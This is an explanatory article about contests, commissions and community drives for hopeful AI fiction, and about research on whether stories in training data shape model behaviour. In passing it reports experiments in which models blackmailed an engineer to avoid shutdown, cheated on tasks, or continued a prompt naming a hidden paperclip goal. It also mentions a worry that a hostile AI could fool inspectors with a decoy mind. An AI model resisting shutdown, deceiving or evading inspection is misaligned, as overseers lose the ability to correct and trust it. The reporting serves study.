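# Hopeful AI fiction written by people: contests, commissions and community drives

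## Why write hopeful stories about AI for a machine to read?

Hopeful AI fiction depicts advanced artificial intelligence that behaves well, or whose arrival goes well for people. It includes imagined future worlds with stories set in them. Since 2022, foundations, nonprofits and online communities have sought such writing through prizes, fees and public appeals. Some want to change what people expect of the future. Others want the stories to enter the data companies use to train AI models, hoping that later models will behave like the AI characters.

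### How a language model learns from text

A language model is an AI system that predicts text. Companies use such models to build chatbots and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Training starts with pretraining, the longest stage. The developer collects a training corpus, a very large body of text from websites, books, news and computer code. At every point in this text, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model slightly to improve later predictions. Developers measure the corpus in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

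The essay *llms roleplay characters* illustrates the task with a moisturizer review that the reader has to continue as the reviewer would. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of a story from a Claude model fresh from pretraining. All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. Completing a story like that takes more than completing a review, because the model needs some working picture of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate "personas". These include real and fictional people and real and fictional AI systems.

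A model at this stage continues documents and has no settled character. In 2021 researchers made one act as an assistant by showing it fourteen sample conversations in which an "Assistant" behaved helpfully, then having it continue a new one. *Signifier flotation devices* (2025) traces Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, back to that character. Companies now add post-training, in which they reward the replies they prefer. Some also add midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training that uses text they have selected for a purpose. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one of the many personas that the model learned in pretraining.

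### The argument from stories to behaviour

That persona is an AI, and the model learned what AIs are like from text, much of it written before any working chatbot existed. The case for hopeful AI fiction is that models draw on the AI characters in that text when they play an AI themselves. Much fiction, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, shows AI turning on people, so adding enough stories with good AI characters should make models behave better.

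In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the pessimistic half of this argument in *Self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. An AI is "aligned" if it acts as people want it to and "misaligned" otherwise. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI behaving badly. Each step in the argument is an empirical claim, and some have much better evidence than others.

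The best-supported claim is that models act on what their training text says about AI. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The researchers included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but when they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. In a second experiment, at Anthropic, researchers trained one copy of Claude on invented documents that described it as a habitual cheat on its tasks, and another copy on documents that described it as honest. The first copy cheated more when a task made cheating tempting.

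The AI Futures Project, the group behind the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, gives two reasons to discount the cheating experiment in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The experiment's researchers added the documents in concentrated form after pretraining, which makes them far more prominent than the same text scattered through a corpus. Post-training aimed at behaviour then cut the cheating sharply. Both points are fair, and they limit how far the result applies to ordinary web text.

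Marks and colleagues offer stranger evidence. They wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. Paperclips are the stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is very hard to see how post-training could have rewarded an interest in them. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that the model draws on such writing, though it is weak evidence about what Claude would do unprompted, because the researchers had written half the sentence.

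People who disagree about whether the corpus tilts towards bad AI have mostly guessed, though somebody could count. The news site Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, estimates that stories, research and discussions about rogue AI number in the thousands, likely millions. The AI Futures Project reckons that there are thousands of stories about good AIs and thousands about bad ones. Turner himself told Transformer that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was likely real.

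Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran the most direct test of the remedy. It had found in 2025 that models placed in invented dilemmas sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if the model then drew on its expectations of AIs in general. They think it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction, an inference from the pattern of results. They then took a model fresh from pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens (about ten million words) of stories in which an AI lives up to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants. Misbehaviour fell substantially on tests that the stories did not imitate.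 A larger set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Separate experiments that varied the pretraining text of smaller models support this finding.

A language model wrote all of Anthropic's stories, which makes them synthetic text. Anthropic chose the stories and placed them at a point in training where they would influence the model. The result is good evidence that stories about well-behaved characters can improve a model's behaviour. It may not apply to stories that people write and post online, because nobody has promised to train on them.

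### Where the idea came from

In January 2024, Roger Dearnaley called for "aligned AI role-model fiction" on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of discussing the risks of AI. He argued that humans are rarely selfless, so a model that imitates them will be at best an ally, like a friend or a well-paid employee. He did not think a mere ally would be safe once it was far more capable than anyone around it. In fiction, though, a writer can imagine a character who loves everybody and wants nothing for itself. Angels and saints come close, but Dearnaley found too few AIs and robots of that kind in literature, so he asked writers to create them and said decent fan fiction would be enough.

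Dearnaley's strict criteria require that the AI character never malfunction or rebel, and that its nature never cause the problem or the plot twist. It has no evil counterpart of its own kind, since that would put a bad example into the text. The story introduces it with the phrase "aligned to", so that a developer could later get a model to take on the whole character by using those words in an instruction. Dearnaley set up a tag on LessWrong to collect the stories. Contributors can post new ones there or link to old ones, noting any edits the old ones would need. New stories should carry a notice that lets others train models on them.

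The idea reached a wider audience in June 2025 through *the void*, a 17,000-word essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025). The essay concerns the assistant character of 2021, which its inventors had specified so thinly that models filled the gaps partly from whatever people were writing about language models. The essay proposed no remedy, but in the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist called the conversation about AI "extremely lopsided" because people describe in loving detail how AI could harm them and treat its possible virtues as an afterthought. It lacked a positive vision as specific as the bad ones, and as good a story. Another participant suggested writing contests. A third liked the thought of a favourite novelist writing an AI's personality, but was uneasy about imposing one person's worldview on everybody. Experiments can show whether a character in a story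 changes a model, but they can't resolve that worry, because somebody still has to decide which character is good.

Many of these writers use the word "hyperstition", meaning a fiction that helps to bring about what it describes. The philosopher Nick Land coined it in the 1990s in the circle of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which Sadie Plant founded and Land later led. *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* reproduces the group's definition, which begins with an "element of effective culture that makes itself real" and goes on to include fictions that work as time-travelling devices. Writers on AI use only the first part of this definition. They also use the word as a verb. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* reports a worry that too much talk of dangerous AI might "hyperstition" it into existence.

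For Land's group, a fiction had to work through the people who believed it. Language models offer a more literal route. *Hyperstition studies*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, describes a loop in which people produce stories about AI, the stories become training data, and the data shapes how AI systems behave. It estimates that between one and ten people work on the subject full time. According to a commenter on *the void*, people in the circle of the pseudonymous writer janus were already trying to get positive material about AI into training data, as deliberate hyperstition.

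### Whom the stories are for, and how sponsors get them

Sponsors often mix the aim of changing human readers with the aim of changing models, but the two require different writing. To change people, a story has to be one that they finish, remember and pass on, and a single success may be enough. Changing models takes a great many stories that are consistent with each other and have a route into somebody's training corpus, whether or not anyone enjoys them. Dearnaley admitted that a perfectly reliable AI makes a rather boring character and tends to cut the drama short. Most plots need something to go wrong, and the AI is the obvious candidate in a story about AI.

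The same conflict arises among people who write dark scenarios. The AI Futures Project defends publishing its own by arguing that one more story hardly affects a model but may prompt many readers to think about the future of AI. A sponsor who cares only about the effect on models would weigh that tradeoff differently.

Organizers can also choose between contests, commissions and drives to get the stories. A contest pays a few winners and gets everyone else's entries for free. It can reward people who direct an AI as well as people who write. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 426*, for example, advertised $10,000 for the best AI-generated fiction, with free computing for every entrant. A commission pays an agreed fee for each story, so the sponsor can specify the AI character in advance, but the total cost grows with every story. Dearnaley wanted the AI companies and Open Philanthropy, a large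 charitable funder, to consider commissions. A drive asks for unpaid work, as his LessWrong tag does, so the number of stories depends on how much people are willing to write for free.

The choice between a contest, a commission and a community drive depends on the intended reader. People will mostly see only a contest's winning entries. In a training corpus, though, a losing entry is about as useful as a winning one of the same length, provided the organisers keep it and have the right to pass it on.

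### A fragile plan, but a cheap one

The simplest objection is that nobody should want AI safety to depend on what the internet says about AI. The AI Futures Project compares the situation to being locked in a self-driving car whose destination can only be set by the sum of all human text, and begging people never to write about Death Valley. Janus, commenting on nostalgebraist's essay, similarly argued that an alignment method is brittle if it fails whenever a model is exposed to the wrong ideas, and that it would be better to find that out early. Janus also thought that the text earlier models leave in the corpus influences later models more than any particular discussion does. If so, stories written by people may also have less influence than the large amount of text models produce.

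Two Anthropic researchers added other reasons in the same thread. Evan Hubinger argued that post-training overwhelms whatever expectations a model brings from pretraining. Sam Marks pointed out that developers will sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident, such as when a model cheats on a software test, and that users can always give a model evidence that the humans around it are hostile. Reassuring training data doesn't protect against either problem. A self-described science fiction writer, replying to Transformer, went further and argued that fictional and real AIs misbehave for the same reason, which is that seeking power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal. On this view, a capable system would come to do both without having read any fiction.

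Hubinger's claim now looks too strong. In *Teaching Claude Why*, which he and Marks co-wrote, Kutasov and colleagues report that the gains from stories and constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. Marks also co-wrote the paper on personas. In its summary of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic suggests putting more positive "AI role models" into training data, since familiar fictional AIs such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator are poor ones. None of this resolves the point about fragility, and Anthropic uses the stories alongside several other kinds of training.

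Defenders of the attempt mostly reply that it costs little. The AI Futures Project had remarked, half in jest, that if bad stories make bad AI, then a million stories about AIs cooperating with humans should put everyone "in a great place". Its other argument, that any one story is a drop in the ocean, applies to hopeful fiction as much as to dark fiction, so a hopeful effort would need many stories. Aaron Silverbook took up the challenge with a $5,000 grant from Astral Codex Ten to produce about five thousand novels. In *Silicon Morality Plays* he announced that they were done and described a further corpus of a billion tokens. He wrote that he did not really expect the further corpus to work, but it seemed "relatively cheap", so he thought it was worth trying. Language models wrote his novels, at about a dollar of grant money each. People cannot write at that price, so a sponsor who wants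 human authors needs some reason to prefer them.

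## What have contests and commissions for human readers produced?

Sponsors began using hopeful AI fiction to change people's minds before machines could write passable stories cheaply. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit best known for its work on threats to human survival, opened a worldbuilding contest on 1 January 2022 and closed entries in April, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

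Worldbuilding means inventing a fictional setting in enough detail that stories can happen in it. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, one of the institute's leaders, gave the example of *Star Wars*, where faster-than-light travel is easy but AI is apparently hard, since the robots are only about as clever as people. He wanted entrants to apply the same method to the real world. He argued that a society, like a person, needs some idea of where it wants to end up. A parent who pictures only disasters may protect a child well but miss the child's opportunities.

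### The rules of a bright 2045

The organisers fixed the outline of the world in advance. The year is 2045, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) has existed for at least five years. Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, defined AGI as AI at least as good as a human at every task. The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising. No major war or other global catastrophe has happened, and the future looks bright. Entrants had to explain how this world came about and make it both plausible and desirable.

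The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page lists four required parts for each entry. Entrants wrote a timeline with two events and one data point, such as a rise in GDP, for every year from 2022 to 2045. They also wrote two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following somebody through a day in 2045. They answered fourteen set questions, nearly all in under 250 words, including how their world had kept AGI safe, how it had avoided an arms race, and how long its richest and poorest people lived. Finally, they submitted a picture, a video, a piece of music or another non-text work. An entry could therefore contain up to 2,000 words of fiction and almost twice as many words of explanation.

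Several commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Future of Life Institute had posted its launch announcement, objected that no entry could be plausible under the rules. They expected AGI to lead within a couple of years to AI far beyond human ability, and then to upheaval in politics and technology. They therefore thought it inconsistent for a world to have had AGI for five years and still have the old balance of power. One worried that stories set in such a world would teach readers false assumptions.

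Someone partly responsible for the rules replied that the organisers had deliberately changed one thing and kept the rest of the world fairly similar. They added that a fast transition was not guaranteed, and that the forecasting site Metaculus then gave about a 20% chance that it would take more than five years. A one-in-five scenario is a good setting for a thought experiment, but the institute also hoped that the winning worlds would serve as "detailed roadmaps", which should probably start from a more likely scenario.

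### Entries, prizes and winners

The institute usually advertised up to $100,000 in prizes, but *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an article from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, put the figure at up to $140,000. The prize list seems to explain the larger figure. One prize of $20,000, two of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000 add up to $60,000, and the judges could award another $10,000 at their discretion. To encourage people to work together, the institute doubled the prize for a team of five. If teams of that size had won everything, the total would have been $140,000. The overall winner seems to have worked alone, so the institute probably paid less.

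The contest drew 144 teams, made up of 352 people from 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists. The institute published their worlds online, and the public had a month to comment before the final ranking. There were 18 ranked prizes, so nearly every finalist could expect some money.

"To Light", by Mako Yass of Auckland, won first place. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), a podcast about the entries, describes its world as one where AI developers agree on an inspection process that exposes dangerous systems before anyone releases them. Yass envisioned researchers learning to decode an AI's internal knowledge, asking the AI what the world would look like if they set it free, and taking any alarming answers to world leaders.

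Little of that scheme fitted into the entry. While still a finalist, Yass published a long appendix to explain it and to admit doubts that had seemed irresponsible to raise in work for the public. The most serious was that a hostile AI might build a second, innocent-looking mind for the inspectors to read. A writer asked to make readers hopeful has a reason to leave out that doubt, even if specialists would most want to discuss it.

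Two worlds shared second place. In "Peace Through Prophecy", by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, governments use prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to make better decisions. Countries copy each other's successful reforms, and their wiser governments agree on a plan for building advanced AI safely. The other was "Core Central", by seven researchers at two Cambridge research centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

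### Core Central

The world of "Core Central", which CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) calls "Meraki", has a single AI administration. Its head, Core Central, runs on the largest supercomputer ever built, underground in an unclaimed part of Antarctica. Lower-level continental and regional Cores administer their own areas, and specialised ones look after particular parts of society. The Cores are largely autonomous, because no machine could process everything in one place, but they exchange information and instructions almost constantly.

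Most people hardly notice the Cores, which are too alien to talk to. The fictional world therefore also has Avatars, jovial and often embodied AIs that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. A United Nations agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, employs officers who ensure that Core Central considers many cultures and values in its decisions. People are gradually escaping the need to work, and many spend their free time on education or hobbies.

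The form suits this sort of invention. Entrants had to answer set questions about a new institution, a transformed sector and who holds power, and the team's answers describe a world in which these fit together. Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, picked out an entry by seven specialists in AI governance, very likely this one, and praised it by comparing it to a UN report or a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson.

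The reason the AI behaves well gets much less attention. In the team's summary, funding for alignment research grows vastly from the late 2020s, and the research succeeds. The safeguards are also odder than they first appear, because an AI system founded the agency that watches over Core Central, and some of the agency's officers are Avatars, which take instructions from the Cores. The full entry may defend this arrangement, but a reader of the summary has to take it more or less on trust that the system is good.

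Other finalists made the AI more of a character. Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, imagined TAI, an AGI with a direct link to almost every human brain. TAI runs a currency that people earn by doing good and that loses value if they hoard it. She also hosts an ecstatic shared experience in which people feel one another's lives. Humans don't directly control TAI, but she has told them that "she loves every soul", and they trust her. A team of three from Nairobi imagined people raising over a thousand AGIs, modelled on the human brain, much as they would raise infants. Their entry offers an explanation of why the AIs are good, which few stories of any kind do. The team's theory was that a mind that grows up among caring people would acquire something like a human moral sense, and so would see what is wrong with turning everybody into paperclips.

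### From contest to screen

The institute wanted the worlds to reach people who would never read a contest entry. Its launch post mentioned working with screenwriters and placing the short stories in prominent outlets. In *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) announced the winners and a follow-up, the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest. The institute ran it with the Writers Guild of America East and Hollywood, Health and Society, a group that works with screenwriters. Writers had to submit the pilot of a television series set in a future most people would like to live in, and show how the world had got there.

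The podcast followed in September 2023, more than a year after the contest ended, with interviews about eight of the worlds. It seems to have been the main way of bringing them to a wider audience.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, took a cheaper approach through its Existential Hope programme. Its 2026 challenge offered $5,000 for the best world with AI and five prizes of $1,000 in categories such as most inspiring vision and best institution. Anyone aged 16 or over could enter after taking a free online course of about 90 minutes, in which they built their world step by step through assignments. The organisers promised to show every submission in a public gallery, which makes sense if the entrants are the people whose minds the programme hopes to change.

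### The Future Vision XPRIZE

XPRIZE, a foundation that runs technology competitions, offered far more money in March 2026, when it opened a $3.5 million contest for optimistic science fiction films. Its founder, Peter Diamandis, challenged Quiroz-Gutierrez to name one positive film about technology (*Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, 2026). If dystopia is the only future people see, he asked, "why would you want to live there?" He hoped the contest would foster something like *Star Trek*. Rod Roddenberry, the son of the show's creator, backed the prize and helped judge it.

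According to XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, entrants submitted a three-minute film or trailer and a treatment, or prose outline, of up to twelve pages. They could use live action, animation, AI or a mixture. The Observer's *XPrize's Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood's Dystopian Narrative* (2026) adds that AI could not write the script. Diamandis planned to post all the trailers and "flood" YouTube with hopeful futures. He thought growing fear of AI would otherwise lead to serious social unrest.

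Google joined through 100 ZEROS, its film initiative with the talent management company Range Media Partners. It promised the winner creative and production support and encouraged entrants to use its AI video tool, Flow. Google develops AI, so it has an interest in how films portray the technology.

The Future Vision XPRIZE drew more than 2,500 entries, about seventeen times as many as the worldbuilding contest. Not all were hopeful AI fiction, because the brief covered technology in general. Kelley and Inteligencia, in *Future Vision XPRIZE*, found AI and robotics among the themes of the fifty official selections, along with oceans, long life and contact with aliens. Their three favourites were about inherited memories, shared dreams and a space trucker.

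XPRIZE later added a note acknowledging concerns about the contest's judging and the content of some videos, and said it had removed videos inconsistent with its values from its YouTube playlist. A partner had managed the review until then, and XPRIZE promised to take an active part in the final stages. Inviting thousands of strangers to publish their visions evidently creates problems that a commission avoids.

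An independent filmmaker who works under the name Jeff Synthesized won the Future Vision XPRIZE grand prize in Los Angeles on 25 September 2026 for *The Gifted*. Its hero is an eleven-year-old boy who tries to rebuild his dead mother as an AI from her texts, voice and diary. Mega (2026) reports in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* that Synthesized made the trailer with AI. Four runners-up received $100,000 each.

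The headline sum of $2.5 million is an investment in a feature film in return for a share of it. Synthesized also gets $100,000 to develop the screenplay and $50,000 for coming first in a public vote. The contest in effect chose who would receive a commission, and its main product, the full-length film, doesn't exist yet.

The story can draw its drama from the boy's grief, which gets around Dearnaley's worry that reliable AI characters are dull. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, describes how something then emerges across the town's networks and quietly cares for everyone. Viewers may well find that moving, but an AI safety researcher might notice that an AI has spread through a town's computers, apparently without permission, and that the story is hopeful only because the AI turns out to be kind.

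In both Rapple's TAI and Core Central, people have handed over or lost a great deal of power, and the AI uses it well. This can reassure a human audience, which wants to know whether life will be good. It is a much more doubtful example for a future model to copy, since developers mostly want AI systems that stay within the limits people set. Before using the winners of these contests as training data, a sponsor would need to decide whether benevolent AI rulers are the characters it wants.

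### Contests that paid for warnings

Other sponsors have paid for fiction about what could go wrong, though the two groups overlap. AI Fables, a small contest in 2023, offered prizes of $1,500, $1,000 and $500 for short stories that conveyed ideas about AI risk. It drew between 33 and 40 entries. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, won first prize with "The King and the Golem", a story about how hard it is to be sure that a person, a tool or a belief deserves trust. It also suggests that trusting nothing has drawbacks. Alexander Wales came second with "The Oracle and the Agent", about decision-making that is better than a human's.

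The organisers also held a short writing retreat, where a few participants produced about 21 more stories and scripts. That is more than half as many pieces as the open contest produced, so the retreat compares well for a sponsor who wants finished work.

The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a bright 2045, also ran a much larger warning contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, from May to August 2024. It sought creative material to teach people about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and its risks. Nine judges chose from over 180 submissions and awarded a grand prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000 each. The $70,000 total matches the basic prize list of the worldbuilding contest, which drew a roughly similar number of entries. On this limited comparison, creative people seem about as willing to work on doom as on hope for the same money, although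 the tasks were far from equal. A worldbuilding entry needed a timeline of more than twenty years, two stories, fourteen answers and an artwork.

In its 2022 launch post, the institute cautioned that vivid pictures of disaster make people respond to the possibility of a bad outcome and ignore how probable it is, so they may turn against a technology altogether. The usual remedy is to pair the danger with something positive, which the institute hoped the winning worlds would supply. Two years later, it was paying for depictions of the danger in another contest. The two contests can complement each other, but nobody seems to have tested whether audiences who see both respond as the theory predicts.

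A later competition, Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, offered over $100,000 for digital media based on an essay by Aguirre. Its organisers wanted the work to reach more people and move them to act. The United Nations has also asked young people for cautionary stories, through Youth4Disarmament's *Sci-Fi Futures Youth Challenge*. Jord Nguyen of Vietnam won first prize among the novels for a story about military AI. Nguyen said it showed only one of many ways humanity could make the technology go wrong.

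A cautionary story only has to make the disaster believable. Yelizarova thought hopeful futures were much harder to imagine, because a detailed one needs answers to some of the world's most pressing problems. The worldbuilding entries support her view. Entrants explained institutions at length but often spent only a sentence or two on the central question of why the AI is good.

### Have any of these changed what people think?

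No organiser appears to have published a survey of people's opinions before and after reading or watching the work. The Future of Life Institute describes what it hoped the worldbuilding contest would inspire and counts its entrants, but reports no effect on readers. The public comments on the finalists and the audience vote for *The Gifted* show what people liked, but not whether their views of AI changed. People who chose to watch fifty optimistic trailers were also probably fairly optimistic already.

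Audience figures are scarce too. The podcast host Zencastr lists 78 plays for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about the first-placed world and 33 for the one about "Core Central". Most podcast listeners use other services, so the true totals must be higher, perhaps many times higher. Even so, there is no sign that the worlds reached a mass audience, as dystopian films have.

The case for expecting an effect rests largely on *Star Trek*. Diamandis credits the series with setting the course of his career, and XPRIZE points out that it showed handheld communicators and voice assistants long before anybody could buy them. His testimony is believable, but he became a technology entrepreneur and now funds science fiction. Viewers who went into unrelated careers don't give interviews about the series. The gadgets are also poor evidence about attitudes, since a fictional device can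 become real without making anyone more hopeful.

There is somewhat better evidence that worldbuilding affects the people who do it. Rapple said that making her world was uplifting and showed her a future she wanted to fight for. Aguirre described a 2019 meeting at which some 40 or 50 people built worlds under similar rules. They came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as a doctor or lawyer does, which led to two published papers. He doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought of it otherwise. These accounts come from a finalist and an organiser, and neither had a comparison group. Still, they suggest that the 352 entrants, who had to work out a future for themselves, may have changed more than the people who later read the results.

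*The Gifted* could reach a far larger audience if the film gets made. XPRIZE (2026) has lined up a production company, Google's tools and a scheme for fans to invest. Releasing the film would give its backers the first real chance to test whether a hopeful story about AI changes what a mass audience expects, provided someone surveys viewers before and after they see it.

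## Who has asked people to write stories as training data, and what came of it?

A few organisers have asked people to write stories to train language models. The largest offer, $1.2 million, came before most of the interest in hopeful AI fiction. The sponsor didn't require the stories to be hopeful or to mention AI, but the project is a rare case of people writing fiction for pay to help with AI alignment.

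### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI, opened the Visible Thoughts Project. It wanted to test whether a language model becomes easier to understand if researchers train it to write out its thoughts on the way to its output. An operator could read the thoughts and change them to see whether the output changed too. This training needed many examples, which MIRI decided to buy from writers.

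MIRI chose a form of interactive story familiar from role-playing games. A narrator, the "dungeon master", describes a scene, the player types what their character does, and the narrator describes what happens next. Language models could already run such games with modest success, and MIRI thought a reflective human narrator could explain fairly well how they came up with each passage. Writers would therefore record the narrator's thoughts at every step.

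In MIRI's sample, the player's character has just arrived at a magical academy and hears a shout. According to the narrator's notes, it comes from Morven, an aggressive fire mage who has just found a zombie and will attack it with fire. The character's roommate, Lior, recognises Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the passage the player sees, Lior says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire, and the notes give his reason for worrying. A model trained on thousands of passages paired with notes like these might learn to keep track of what each character knows, and to do so in notes that people could read.

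A complete story, or "run", had about 1,000 steps. Each step needed about 250 words of thoughts, about 50 words of story for the player to read, and a short action by the player. A run was therefore about 300,000 words, as long as three ordinary novels, and most of it was thoughts that players would not see. Writers put thoughts about the fictional world in plain text and facts to remember later in square brackets. They used round brackets for thoughts about the story as a story, such as where the tension lay. MIRI guessed that a run would take a skilled author two months. It expected the world to respond coherently to the characters, but did not expect the quality of a published novel.

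MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs, or nearly seven cents a word. It offered another $1 million to anyone who showed they could produce 100 more, and they could keep whatever they didn't spend on writers. Those 100 runs would total about 30 million words, which MIRI estimated was twenty years of work for one author. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, or people he chose would decide whether a run was good enough. Promising applicants could get their expenses in advance, a desk in Berkeley and regular meetings with researchers.

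Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for the alignment plans that depend on readable thoughts, but he wanted evidence about them. He also wanted to use the prize to recruit people who could run a project like this without constant supervision. MIRI had tried to make the dataset privately in mid-2021, but the work had gone too slowly.

The first acceptable work arrived within about two months, when a LessWrong user called Vanilla_cabs and a team submitted a partial run of 266 steps. MIRI paid $20 a step for early partial runs, so this one earned $5,320, and the team kept extending it. By March 2023, MIRI had stopped offering the $20,000 prizes and was offering $10 a step for new runs. Runs it had approved for full production before that January kept their old rate. The new rate matched the original budget of $1 million for 100 runs of 1,000 steps.

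MIRI shut the project down on 31 May 2024. Its one-sentence notice gives no reason and no count of finished runs. The partial run shows that writers could meet the specification, but the evidence doesn't establish how many of them completed a full-length story.

Progress in AI had probably made the project less useful. In January 2022, the month MIRI accepted the partial run, researchers at Google reported that a large enough model could write out a chain of reasoning if its prompt included a few examples, and that doing so made it better at reasoning tasks. A few examples cost almost nothing, whereas MIRI had planned to buy several hundred novels' worth of text. A reader soon linked to the result under MIRI's announcement.

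Other readers had doubted from the start that the dataset would capture real thinking, because a writer could finish a scene and then invent the thoughts that supposedly led to it. One reader suggested having one person write the thoughts and another write the next passage, with no other contact between them. Several proposed cheaper sources, such as paying people to add commentary to existing books or asking fan fiction authors to annotate their own stories.

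Those proposals would also suit a sponsor of hopeful AI fiction, who might pay for small changes to an existing story instead of a new one. MIRI's experience suggests that money can attract capable writers to an unusual task, but that the sponsor needs time to explain the task and check their work. Applicants who wanted support had to describe a run in their own words and submit four sample exchanges (two good, one borderline and one bad) with a commentary. A sponsor with exact requirements for an AI character would probably need something similar.

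### An unpaid call and nine posts

Roger Dearnaley (2024) called for role-model fiction in *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction* on LessWrong, but offered neither money nor supervision. He welcomed comics, video and audio as well as text, though he noted that text was the most compact. He presented this as work people could do immediately, with skills quite different from those most alignment research needs.

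By late April 2026, more than two years later, LessWrong listed nine posts under Dearnaley's tag. Judging by their titles, none was a story or a link to one. One is his own essay setting out his criteria. Five others are about how models acquire their character or how training text affects it, including nostalgebraist's *the void*. Another is a question about AI governance and looks misplaced. The last two are Aaron Silverbook's progress reports on fiction that language models wrote.

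LessWrong's readers were plainly interested in the subject, giving *the void* 411 points and a research post on AI discourse in pretraining data 200. But people who enjoy analysing how fiction affects a model may not want to write any, or may not be good at it. Some may also have published suitable stories elsewhere, or on LessWrong without the tag, so the list measures only the response to this one call. The call had not gathered any stories in one place that a developer could use.

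When Aaron Silverbook announced his five thousand AI-written novels in November 2025, a commenter was delighted that someone was "actually doing Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction". The commenter wasn't sure that recycling plots already in the training corpus was the best method, but called it "undeniably the cheapest effective one". The novels were the first large body of fiction produced in response to the call for such stories, which had been made nearly two years earlier.

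In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook planned to spend his grant on a website and many thousands of books. He hoped that people who enjoyed using the site would pay two dollars for their own computing, which would let the project support itself. The public would request books and pay for them, so the plan didn't depend on finding thousands of authors. This makes a literal "flood" of stories more plausible than it would be if volunteers had to write them in their spare time.

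The Hyperstition Unslop contest of 2026 also asked people to direct a model, and rewarded them for getting good fiction out of it. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* reproduces comments from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who noted that many of the stories seemed to be allegories about AI, even though the entrants' prompts produced everything from urban horror to martial arts comedy. None of the judges had expected this. A sponsor who orders machine-written stories in bulk may therefore get the model's own AI themes along with the character in the brief.

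### Hyperstition for Good

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) formed in August 2024 to make future AI systems care about animals and digital minds (computer-based beings that might have experiences). In March 2026 it launched the Hyperstition for Good competition with Sentient Futures, a group with similar concerns. They offered $5,000 in prizes for writing about AI that protects such beings. In its *News*, CaML invited people to "write or use an LLM" (large language model) before the 5 May deadline.

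In *Make the future non-human beings deserve ($5k USD in prizes)* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), the organisers argued that existing text about AI and animals is thin and scattered, and often concerns surveillance, factory automation or dystopia. They found almost no positive writing about digital minds. They also cited research by Thilo Hagendorff, Peter Singer and others on "speciesist bias", which found that AI systems pick up and repeat a disregard for animals in their training data.

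A writing drive has a better chance of making a difference with this narrower subject. Many stories about friendly robots already exist, but there may be very few detailed ones about an AI that looks after insects. A modest collection could therefore noticeably change what a corpus contains on the subject, if a developer includes it. It is less clear whether a model would then apply what it learned about insects to anything else.

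Brazilek and Tidmarsh estimated that taking part could take thirty seconds, and it required no login. A visitor typed an idea into the competition's website, where software checked that it concerned sentient beings. A language model then wrote an essay or short story, with random variations in structure, style, setting and species. The software removed some common marks of AI writing, saved the piece and scored it with a compassion probe, which estimates from a model's internal activations how strongly a text expresses compassion. Visitors could generate as many pieces as they liked.

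The organisers still wanted people to supply the ideas. Brazilek and Tidmarsh thought "real prompts from humans" were important for making the stories diverse enough. They also liked having an easy task for supporters who could not write a technical paper or lobby a politician. People could contribute anything from a finished story to one sentence describing a fish farm.

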